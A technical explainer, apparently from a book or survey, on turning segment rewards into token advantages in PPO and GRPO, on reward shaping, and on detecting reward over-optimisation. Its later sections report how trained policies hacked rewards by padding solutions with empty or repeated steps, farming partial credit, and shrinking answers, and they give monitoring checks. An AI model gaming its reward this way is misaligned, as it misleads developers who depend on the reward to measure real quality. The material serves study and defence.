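PPO and GRPO both update a policy token by token, and each token's advantage sets the direction and size of its update. A segment reward affects the policy only after the algorithm converts it into advantages. PPO does this with a value model. The usual form of GRPO does not accept segment rewards, so researchers have to modify it to use them.

### From a segment reward to a token update in PPO

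As in Wu and colleagues' formula, PPO pays each segment's reward at the segment's last token. A token's *return* is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The value model V predicts the return from the text so far, and the error in its prediction at token t is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

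The error is positive if the token turned out better than the value model expected. Generalised advantage estimation, which PPO takes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the errors from each token onwards:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, the advantage is the token's own error, so it depends heavily on the value model. With λ = 1, the advantage is the return minus the value model's prediction.

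The table uses the sentence rewards from the running example (0.3, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.3) and treats each sentence as one step, with γ = 1 and no KL penalty. It assumes that an average sentence earns 0.1 and that the value model has learned this. The last two columns instead use the single late reward, with a value model that predicts the final score equally well.

| Sentence | Segment reward | Predicted remaining reward, before and after | Error | Predicted final score, before and after | Error |
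|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 0.4, 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.3 | 0.3, 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 3 (false) | −0.5 | 0.2, 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.3 | 0.1, 0 | +0.2 | 0.2, then the actual 0.4 | +0.2 |

If the value model is perfect, segment rewards that add up to the overall reward don't change the update. They help because real value models are imperfect, especially early in training, and because GRPO doesn't have one. With segment rewards, the value model must predict the reward still to come. A model like TCRM, which predicts the final score, would work with them only if the developer subtracted the rewards already given from its prediction.

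The choice of λ affects how much segment rewards can help. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, the first token of an 80-token answer gets only 1.7% of the final reward directly ($0.95^{79}$), and the rest has to come through the value model's predictions. If there is also a reward at the end of the token's own 20-token sentence, the token gets 38% of that reward directly.

PPO then increases or decreases the token's probability according to its advantage. If ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, the objective in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) is

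$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, or a token with a negative advantage 20% less probable.

### How much noise each kind of credit adds

Suppose the rewards for the four sentences vary independently across sampled answers, each with variance s². The update for the third sentence can use all four rewards or only some of them.

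| Credit for sentence three | Variance | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 4s² | Nothing |
| Rewards from sentence three onwards | 2s² | Only rewards that sentence three can't affect |
| Its own reward | s² | Its effect on sentence four |

The policy has already written the first two sentences when it starts the third, so their rewards add noise but no information about the third. Dropping them halves the number of samples needed for the same precision. Dropping the fourth sentence's reward halves it again but can reward the wrong behaviour. If the third sentence gives a wrong birth date and the fourth calculates an age from it, the third is not penalised for the wrong age. Similarly, a dull definition might earn little itself but make the next sentence much clearer, and it would get no credit for doing so.

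A value model can provide most of this reduction even when the reward arrives only at the end. After two sentences, an accurate prediction of the final score includes what those sentences earned, so subtracting it from the final score reduces the variance from 4s² to 2s². With λ = 0, PPO also replaces the actual reward for sentence four with the value model's estimate after sentence three. This reduces the variance to s² and still counts the expected effect on sentence four. But any error in the value model then enters the update directly, and unlike random noise, it may not average out.

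Assuming that the rewards are independent is optimistic. For example, if the reward model overrates a confident tone, all four scores may be too high, and none of these choices corrects that.

### Segment rewards in GRPO

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts this average from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often sample far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing responses within the group. But the average is the same at every position, so it can't remove the noise from the first two sentences when GRPO updates the third.

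*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also describes a version for step rewards. It normalises all the step rewards in the group together, and then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and the steps after it. More recent methods keep the response's advantage and add a local term. In *GRPO-VPS* (2026), the advantage for segment k of response i is

$$A_{i,k} = (r_i - \bar r) + \alpha\, \Delta C_k,$$

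where $\Delta C_k$ is the increase in the model's belief in the correct answer after that segment, and α is 1.2. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) has a similar sum for each action of a search agent.

To compare the three, suppose the group contains only the running example and a flawless answer whose four sentences earn 0.3 each. For the last row, the sentence rewards stand in for the changes in belief. The advantages for the running example are:

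| Method | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum of later normalised rewards | −1.51 | −1.89 | −2.27 | +0.38 |
| Response advantage plus local term | −0.04 | −0.04 | −1.00 | −0.04 |

The second method no longer penalises sentence four for an earlier mistake, but it penalises the two true sentences before the mistake even more than ordinary GRPO does. PPO's value model would reduce that penalty by rating the answer as good up to that point. The third method singles out the false sentence. Its local term has the low variance of a sentence's own reward, while the response advantage still accounts for effects on later text. However, *GRPO-VPS* needs a known correct answer, which most preference data doesn't have.

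In the second method, the order of summing and subtracting the average affects how much credit early steps get. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the average before summing, so steps of average quality get no credit just for coming early. Agrawal and colleagues sum first in VeriGate, so early steps get higher advantages than equally good later ones.

A developer can also estimate the value at several points in a response by sampling continuations, as *Attention as a Compass* (2025) does at branching points. It computes a segment's advantage from the rise in estimated value since the start of the response and the rise since the previous branching point. Sampling avoids training a value model but requires extra generation, which is why dense rewards performed worse than plain GRPO in the equal-compute comparison described earlier.

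### Changing the timing without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards during a task without changing which policy is best. The developer chooses a *potential* Φ, a score for each state, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the policy moves from state s to state s′. With γ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel, and the additions come to the final potential minus the starting one. If every finished response has a final potential of zero, the additions lower every total for a given prompt by the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$. The ranking of responses stays the same, and so does the best policy, with or without a KL penalty. Any improvement must come from easier learning.

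The conditions are easy to break in text generation. The potential can depend only on the text so far, and γ has to match the training value. Finished texts are all different, so the developer has to set their potential to zero explicitly. Wu and colleagues' detoxification rewards meet this condition because the last sentence's reward already includes the final score. If they had also added the overall reward at the end, they would have counted the final score twice, halving the effective weight of the KL penalty. If the increments had come from a different scorer, such as a factuality model, its final score would have become a second goal.

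Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best, unless the developer knows more about the task. They traced some well-known failures to such rewards. In one case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle got a reward for moving towards its destination and learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly. With a potential, the added rewards would have summed to zero over a full circle. ALaRM's bonus for each extra sentence, true or false, is a similar mistake because it adds to the total without any matching deduction.

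Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards produces the same updates as building the potential into the initial value estimates. The proof doesn't cover a large neural network trained with PPO, but the idea carries over. A good potential gives the policy information that a value model would otherwise have to learn.

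Aspect rewards usually change the goal. If a developer adds 0.5 for every sentence that a factuality model accepts, two answers with the same overall reward can have different totals. The developer may want this, but then a better policy doesn't show that giving rewards earlier helped. To check whether a method changes the goal or only the timing of rewards, a developer can add up the finer rewards for each of several responses to one prompt and subtract that response's overall reward. If the difference is the same for every response, only the timing has changed.

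Even rewards with the right total can train the policy badly if they depend on later text. In the earlier example of two sentences that state the same fact, the total reward is 0.3 with or without the repetition, and Shapley values give each sentence 0.15. When PPO updates the second sentence, it counts only the rewards from that sentence on, so it credits the repetition with 0.15. But the repetition didn't raise the total, because it lowered the first sentence's reward from 0.3 to 0.15. Rewarding each addition to the text by how much it changes the score avoids this problem, because later text cannot alter earlier rewards.

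### What outcome data can teach in theory

To compare learning from totals with learning from step scores, Jia and colleagues fit step rewards to the recorded totals, as described earlier. Their theorem bounds the error in the average reward that the fitted rewards predict for a new policy π:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here J is the true average and Ĵ is the prediction. H is the number of steps, N the number of recorded responses, |R| the number of reward functions considered, and δ the allowed chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that action appears in that state in the recorded data.

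C surprisingly involves single steps, even though the data contains only totals. A fit could overrate the first half of a response, underrate the second half by the same amount, and still match the total. But in a board game, many openings can lead to the same position. If the fit overrated only some of those openings, its ratings of the moves that followed couldn't cancel the error for all of them, and some totals would be wrong.

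This check doesn't exist for text, because there is only one way to reach a given unfinished answer. C therefore becomes the ratio for complete responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, and that ratio grows fast. If a new policy makes each of 80 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 2,000 times as likely, which multiplies the error bound by about 45.

The proof also assumes that one fixed policy produced all the recorded responses, that the candidates include the true reward function, and that the totals are exact. For preferences, the bound has another factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The paper leaves methods that collect new data during training, as PPO and GRPO do, to future work. The theorem does not account for the amount of computation needed or for noisy updates. It is therefore compatible with the variance example, because the totals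 may contain enough information even if PPO needs many samples to extract it.

Their second result, which is more directly useful for designing step rewards, concerns rewards estimated by sampling continuations from some policy μ. They prove that μ's advantage, the improvement each step makes in μ's expected final score, is a valid step reward for any μ. This fits the theory of potentials, since the advantage equals the original reward plus the change in μ's predicted value. The expected score itself, called the Q-function, can fail as a step reward. In a problem they constructed, the policy that was best under the Q-function scored at least 1/3 below the best possible reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

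Suppose, for example, that the expected score after each sentence is 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 for one answer, and 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 for another. Adding up the expected scores gives 2.2 and 1.4, so the worse answer gets the higher total because it looked promising for longer. If both answers start from zero, adding up the changes in expected score gives 0.4 and 0.8, the correct final scores.

### Larger actions instead of finer rewards

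*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes credit assignment easier without adding rewards. The policy still writes one token at a time, but PPO treats a group of tokens, by default a fixed-length run, as one action. Each group gets one value, one advantage and one probability ratio, which is the product of its tokens' ratios. The reward still comes at the end. With groups of five, an 80-token answer has 16 actions, and at λ = 0.95 the first action gets 46% of the final reward directly, compared with 1.7% when each token is its own action. Raising λ could give the first token a similar share without grouping, so single-token PPO with a higher λ would be a useful comparison.

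In a summarisation task, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the method took 1,700 updates to reach about the same reward as ordinary PPO did after 3,700. Human judges preferred its final summaries to ordinary PPO's in 74% of comparisons, and preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's in 69%. In dialogue, they preferred the method's answers in only 52% and 56% of comparisons. Each evaluation used 50 examples, so the dialogue results could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on only 58% to 64% of summaries.

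The paper's percentage gains in reward make these results look more precise than they are, because a preference reward has no natural zero. For the 7B summariser, the average reward rose from 1.90 to 2.47, which the paper reports as a 30% gain, but adding 5 to every score would turn the same increase into 8%. The programming results are easier to interpret, because a compiler supplied the reward and tests graded the programs. The share of problems the 7B model solved on the first attempt rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

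Chai and colleagues also varied the group size. Groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens and whole responses all earned higher rewards than single tokens. For summaries, treating the whole response as one action earned the highest reward, though GPT-4 preferred the summaries from groups of 5. For dialogue, groups of 10 earned the most. Fixed-length groups also earned more than groups that followed the grammar. These results suggest that single tokens can be too small a unit for PPO even when the reward model stays the same. The experiments didn't use sentence rewards, so they don't show that such rewards are unnecessary.

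### Sending each reward to its relevant tokens

Even with finer actions and earlier rewards, several aspect rewards can still be applied to the same tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, published in October 2026, addresses this with a method called MRTPO. Its baseline, GDPO, is a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. As the first section explained, MRTPO differs from GDPO only in which tokens receive each reward.

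Suppose a database query is well formed and runs without errors, but returns the wrong result because it uses "at least 30" instead of "more than 30". GDPO adds the credit for format and execution to the penalty for the wrong result, and gives the same sum to every token. MRTPO puts most of the penalty on the faulty comparison.

To find the relevant tokens, MRTPO runs the policy over its own finished response twice. One run includes the information behind all the checks, such as the required format and a correct query, and the other leaves out the information for one check. The relevance $q_{k,t}$ of token t to reward k is the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities at that point. The token's weight is

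$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\, \frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

where $\bar q_k$ is the response's average relevance and β = 0.5 (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). The weights average 1, so each reward keeps its total influence on the response. A token with nine times the average relevance gets a weight of 5, and an irrelevant token keeps 0.5.

| Task and model | Training runs | GDPO | MRTPO |
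|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, Qwen3-4B | 5 | 36.4% ± 1.6 | 38.8% ± 1.5 |
| IFBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 35.7% ± 2.6 | 38.9% ± 2.0 |
| Text-to-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 67.3% ± 1.7 | 68.6% ± 0.2 |
| Text-to-SQL, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 3 | 71.6% ± 0.3 | 73.2% ± 0.2 |

IFBench measures how often a response meets every constraint in an instruction, using constraints the policy didn't see in training. The text-to-SQL score is the average share of correct queries on six test sets. Only the gain for the 7B text-to-SQL model is much larger than the spread between runs. The IFBench gains are probably real but less certain. On MulDimIF, another instruction test, the 7B model did worse with MRTPO (53.5% against 55.3%).

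MRTPO also learned faster. On the text-to-SQL task, the 7B model passed GDPO's final accuracy after 60 of 100 steps. Each step took 10% to 20% longer, but MRTPO still saved time overall. The difference was largest for a small tool-using model that had to learn a required format. After ten steps, the model used the format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and 2% with GDPO, though the two methods reached similar final accuracy.

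When the researchers shuffled the token weights within each response, the 7B query model's accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's. The gain therefore depends on assigning the weights to the right tokens. Using one shared set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so about one percentage point of the gain came from finding important tokens and the remaining 0.6 points came from finding them separately for each reward.

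The text-to-SQL comparison doesn't test placement alone, though, because MRTPO's weights use the correct query to locate the mistake, while GDPO gets only a pass or a fail from it. The instruction task isolates placement better, since the constraints are already in the prompt. The gains were also larger on that task, which has 5 to 13 rewards per prompt, than on the query task, which has three, or the tool task, which has two. That fits the idea that targeting matters more when there are more rewards, although the tasks differ in other ways.

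The paper tested only rewards from programs that check a definite requirement, not human preferences or rubrics scored by a model, and it used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A rubric criterion can be written as text, so the method could in principle be applied to it, but a vague one might change the policy's predictions almost everywhere or hardly at all. A reward for response length has no such text, and the paper recommends spreading it evenly.

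### Settings to choose again

The reward unit and the action unit can differ. A developer can assign rewards per sentence, the level at which annotators agree, and have PPO treat each group of five tokens as one action. Keeping each group within one sentence is simplest, because each action then belongs to one reward.

Normalising each reward before adding them together keeps differences that a plain sum would hide. Suppose two of eight responses pass a hard check and four pass an easier one. A response that passes only the hard check has the same total reward as one that passes only the easier check, so GRPO gives both the same advantage. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, gives them 0.68 and 0.40 before it rescales the batch. But dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. Scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 2 and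 3, even if the first set differs only because the reward model is noisy. When a reward is noisy, it is safer to subtract the average without dividing, as *GRPO-VPS* does.

A discount of γ = 1 is a sensible default for responses of limited length. With γ = 0.99, a reward at token 80 is weighted at 45% when computing the return for the first token, while a reward at token 20 is weighted at 83%. This would give the policy an unintended incentive to put its best sentences first. To reduce noise, a developer can lower λ instead, which relies more on the value model but leaves the goal unchanged.

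Whether an update is clipped depends on how many tokens count as one action. If each of five tokens becomes 5% more likely, no single token reaches a 20% limit, but the group's ratio is 1.28, which exceeds it. Larger groups may therefore need a wider limit. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HTPO*, point out that a token beyond the limit drops out of the update. Their method groups tokens by prompt difficulty, correctness and uncertainty, and keeps some tokens beyond the limit in the update where the policy was uncertain which word to write. They report gains of 8.6% and 6.7% on two maths competitions. Every token in a response still has the same advantage, so the method's "hierarchy" is not a reward hierarchy.

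Clipping limits the change in a token's probability, not the size of its advantage. With only one update per batch, as in MRTPO's query and instruction experiments, every probability ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and a very large token advantage enters the update at full size. MRTPO limits how much advantage it can move between tokens, and S2T-RLHF caps its token weights for a similar reason.

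The KL weight needs retuning whenever finer rewards change the scale of the total. In PPO, the penalty is part of the reward, so if the typical gap between two answers' totals doubles, the same weight restrains the policy half as much. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss and standardises the rewards, which cancels a simple change of scale. Moving the penalty between the reward and the loss therefore changes its strength even at the same weight. A developer comparing two reward designs should check how far each policy moved from the reference model, because equal KL weights don't guarantee equal distances.

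## Detecting when the policy exploits a finer reward

A policy can keep raising its reward after its answers have started to get worse. This is reward over-optimisation, a common form of *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Finer rewards can increase how much the policy gains from an error in the reward model. If the reward model scores a stock phrase 0.1 too high, the policy gains the extra 0.1 once per response from a whole-response score, but once for every sentence containing the phrase from sentence-level rewards.

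### Why quality peaks and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation takes an independent opinion on a very large number of answers, which would be expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its verdicts and then trained policies on the proxies' scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For PPO, the gold score fitted the curve

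$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If quality peaks at a KL of 10, the gain is gone by a KL of about 74.

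Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in that data, but not at the lengths the policy eventually reaches. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise with a quarter of the true reward's variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of true reward on average. True reward then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops.

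The policy with 6 billion parameters didn't over-optimise sooner than the one with 1.2 billion, as their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Like early stopping, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its start but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. The study also treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out the errors that human annotators share.

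### How much optimisation the data can support

More preference data moved the peak up in the 2022 experiments, but without a clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The argument treats training as picking the best of many random draws. If true rewards are normally distributed across responses with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and if a share p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, about 2pM of those are relevant. Once the KL budget K passes about log(pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit on the gain in true reward and may exploit the proxy's errors. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore extends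 the useful budget by only log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained only 80.3%. The first two are nearly indistinguishable here, but in both, the gains from extra comparisons soon become small. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

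They selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy. This matters when using log(pM) as a KL limit, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO uses far more KL than selecting the best of n samples for a similar improvement. The result is more useful as a warning about aspect rewards, since a factuality model trained on a few thousand labels probably tolerates less optimisation than an overall reward model trained on hundreds of thousands.

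Methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model, also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO curve fits these methods too, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Several rewards with different peaks

Suppose the relevance reward becomes unreliable after 300 updates and the factuality reward after 900. Ending training at 300 gives up further factuality gains, but continuing to 900 means optimizing a misleading relevance score for 600 updates.

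*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied overoptimization with GPT-2 and two rewards for replies in everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The evaluation score, which stood in for human ratings, was an average of other automatic measures. When the team trained on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak that reward's *proxy point*.

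The two rewards were correlated, so training a policy on one also changed its score on the other. The team fitted a surface to the evaluation scores from all the runs, and the surface's highest point differed from the two separate peaks. Targeting this joint point worked better than targeting the separate peaks.

Their remedy replaces fixed weights with a target $\theta_j$ for each reward. The policy stays as close as possible to the original model while the average of each reward, $v_j$, has to equal its target. After each batch, the weight moves in proportion to the gap:

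$$\xi_j \leftarrow \xi_j + \eta\,(\theta_j - v_j).$$

The factuality weight falls if the average factuality score is 0.85 and its target is 0.80, and the relevance weight rises if the average relevance score is 0.50 and its target is 0.60. If factuality stays above its target for long enough, its weight becomes negative and training lowers the factuality score. Another version only required each reward to reach at least its target, so it never used negative weights. Its intent score rose too high, and its final results were slightly worse.

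Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights, and the version with exact targets was also more stable than PPO when training ran three times as long. Finding the targets took ten runs, the same number the team allowed for tuning the fixed weights. Targets set 10% too high worsened results, and targets set 10% too low made performance level off early. A search that adjusted the targets during a single run of twice the length also worked well, but the range of sensible targets was small, so the search was fairly likely to get a lucky start.

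The experiment used one small model, two rewards and no human ratings, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of how much it would likely help a current model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes adapting the method to a single learned reward model by running PPO several times without a KL penalty, comparing each run with a gold model, and using the most conservative peak as the target.

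Adapting the weights doesn't prevent over-optimisation if the targets serve another purpose. *JudgePanel* (2026) also adjusts each reward's weight according to its distance from a target, but to shift effort from easy rewards to hard ones. Its limits keep every weight from falling to zero, so the policy can continue to raise a reward that is past its target.

### Steps that earn reward without solving the problem

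In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with PPO. The policy got a reward for a correct final answer plus a process reward model's score for every step. It was less accurate than a policy trained with the final-answer reward alone, and its solutions grew much longer.

Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 although neither stated a pattern or a formula. Later steps were single words or emoji. Some scored only 0.12 or 0.20, but the step scores were summed, so every positive score raised the total, which reached 146.

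A developer can look for this weakness before training. Gao, Xu and colleagues took correct solutions, added nonsense steps at the end or repeated a middle step, and recalculated the total reward. The padded versions scored far higher than the originals. A length penalty didn't fix this, and repeating the last sentence enough times made the padded solution score higher under either a length penalty or length normalisation.

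The paper proposes two changes. *Clip* replaces each step score r with min(r − η, 0). With a threshold η of 0.8, steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 receive 0, 0 and −0.6, and another step at 0.9 adds nothing. *Delta* uses the differences between the scores of neighbouring steps, so most of the scores cancel and the total stays bounded, much as in the detoxification rewards. The paper reports that both changes made training more stable. However, no step can earn a positive reward under Clip, which creates an incentive to write fewer steps that only the reward for a correct answer counteracts.

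### Sum or minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the sum itself. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its weakest step.

| Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

When step scores are summed, adding an easy fourth step raises the reward by 0.9, while improving the weak step from 0.2 to 0.7 raises it by only 0.5. If the reward is instead the lowest step score, only improving the weak step raises it.

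With summed rewards, adding the fourth step also raises the weak third step's return from 0.2 to 1.1. PURE gives the minimum reward to every step up to and including the weakest, and zero to later steps, so the four returns are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.

In practice, PURE multiplies each step score by a weight that is larger for low scores:

$$r_i^{*} = r_i\,\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}.$$

The result approaches the minimum only as T approaches zero. At T = 1, adding the fourth step raises the example's total from 0.55 to 0.62, so the policy still gains slightly from padding. At T = 0.1, the total stays at about 0.20.

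Training on the sum of step rewards collapsed almost immediately. In one example, it made three introductory "thinking" steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, which teaches the policy to discuss the problem without solving it. When Cheng and colleagues used the minimum step reward instead, the policy performed as well as one trained on verified final answers, in about 30% as many training steps. Their best Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy, which also had verified answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

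Scoring a solution by its lowest step score can reward solutions that are too short, because an extra step can never raise the minimum. If each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has about a 35% chance of avoiding any low scores, compared with 90% for a one-step solution. Cheng and colleagues saw policies reduce their solutions to a single step, and even to none. They changed the baseline to counter the one-step case.

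Taking the minimum also doesn't correct a process model that misjudges the steps. Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy on one process score per solution, such as the minimum or product of the step scores, and found that this score rose while the verifier's score stayed flat. On harder problems, their process model gave many correct solutions low scores. The two papers used different process models and assigned credit differently, so their results don't conflict. Together, the results support keeping some verified answers in the training signal.

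### Partial credit and rubrics

Rubrics can be exploited in a similar way, because a policy can collect points for parts of an answer without producing a good whole. Early policies in the checklist work did this by writing overviews. The team added a requirement to address this, which took little effort, but someone had to notice the problem first.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a model judge that gives partial credit for progress on a maths problem. The correct answer, 117, earns 1.0, and a known near miss, 118, earns 0.6. Other answers earn credit for their steps. According to the paper, policies often "farm" such credit by repeating early steps. The judge therefore flags loops, and a looping solution with the wrong answer loses 0.3. A fixed penalty works only if repetition can't earn more than the penalty takes away. The reward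 also can't fall below zero, so looping solutions that earned 0.1 and 0.3 before the penalty both score zero, and the policy can't learn which was better.

Contradictory answers are another useful test. Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question meets all four criteria in the earlier table and then adds that the doctor could give the full 780 mEq at once. If the judge checks each criterion separately, the answer can score 3.0 out of 3.0, because none of the four forbids the dangerous alternative. A developer can write a few dozen such answers before training and see whether they outscore honest ones. A new criterion can close each gap, but the judge then has one more check to make for every sampled response.

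### What to monitor during training

A rising total reward doesn't distinguish improvement from exploitation. The table lists signs that do, along with the price of each remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers get longer or contain more segments | Every segment adds to the total, as in ALaRM | Plot the average reward per segment beside the total; score padded copies of good answers | Average or clip the segment rewards. Averaging can hide one error in a long answer, and clipping needs a well-chosen threshold |
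| Safe sentences repeat | The reward model scores sentences without checking whether they add anything | Count near-duplicate sentences; read the highest-scoring answers | Penalise repetition, or reward only changes in score. A penalty also hits useful repetition, and score changes need a model that can judge unfinished text |
| One aspect rises while another falls | The aspects conflict, as in QA-Feedback, or one has passed its peak | Plot each aspect separately and have people judge a sample | Set a target for each reward. This takes several runs or one longer run, plus independent judgments |
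| A few tokens carry most of the reward | The reward model overvalues a phrase, or the method divides its score too sharply | See whether the same words get the reward across unrelated prompts | Cap the token weights. This also weakens the correction of real local errors |
| KL jumps | A faulty batch, an oversized update or a new exploit | Compare each update with the recent trend and read that batch's samples | Return to a checkpoint and reduce the learning rate or raise the KL weight. The developer loses some compute and training slows |
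| Reward rises but a held-out judge's score doesn't | Over-optimisation | Have the judge score answers to the same prompts at regular intervals | Stop early or collect new labels. Stopping gives up later gains, and labels cost money |

The effective number of rewarded tokens, $1/\sum_t w_t^2$, measures how concentrated the reward is, where $w_t$ is token t's share of the summed absolute rewards. It is 80 when 80 tokens share the reward equally, but about 4 when one of them has half and the rest split the other half evenly. A low number isn't necessarily bad, since a single wrong date may deserve most of the penalty. It is more suspicious when the reward is concentrated on the same polite opening in every answer.

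KL normally grows during training, so only a departure from the trend is a warning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. The token-level collapse in S2T-RLHF's tests was also visible in the KL. The checks need to be frequent. Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse within five updates when a verifier accepted long, highly repetitive solutions as correct. A test every hundred updates would catch this too late, but a program can count repeated phrases in every batch with very little computation.

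A held-out judge is the most direct check, but its results are noisy. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points from the peak may be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points. The judge should differ from the reward model in its training data and, if possible, its base model, because if both overrate confident answers, both scores will rise together. Having people periodically judge even a small sample guards against this.

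### Making the reward harder to exploit

Some remedies change the reward before any sign of exploitation appears. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) converts the score into the Bradley–Terry probability that the response beats a reference response. Raising a response's score from level with the reference to 1 point above it increases this reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, which are often the least reliable. However, the signal is weaker among very good answers, and a developer needs a reference response for each prompt. If GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, it can enlarge the small differences between high rewards again.

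Another option is to score each response with several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does. An exploit then has to work on more than one of them. This multiplies the compute needed for scoring and, like extra votes or extra judges, does little against errors the models share.

A developer can also train the reward model to give lower scores to the answers a policy would exploit. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) samples responses, selects among them by reward, and trains the reward model to score the selected ones lower while still predicting the human choices. This can also lower the scores of good answers that the preference data doesn't cover, so the policy may miss real improvements.

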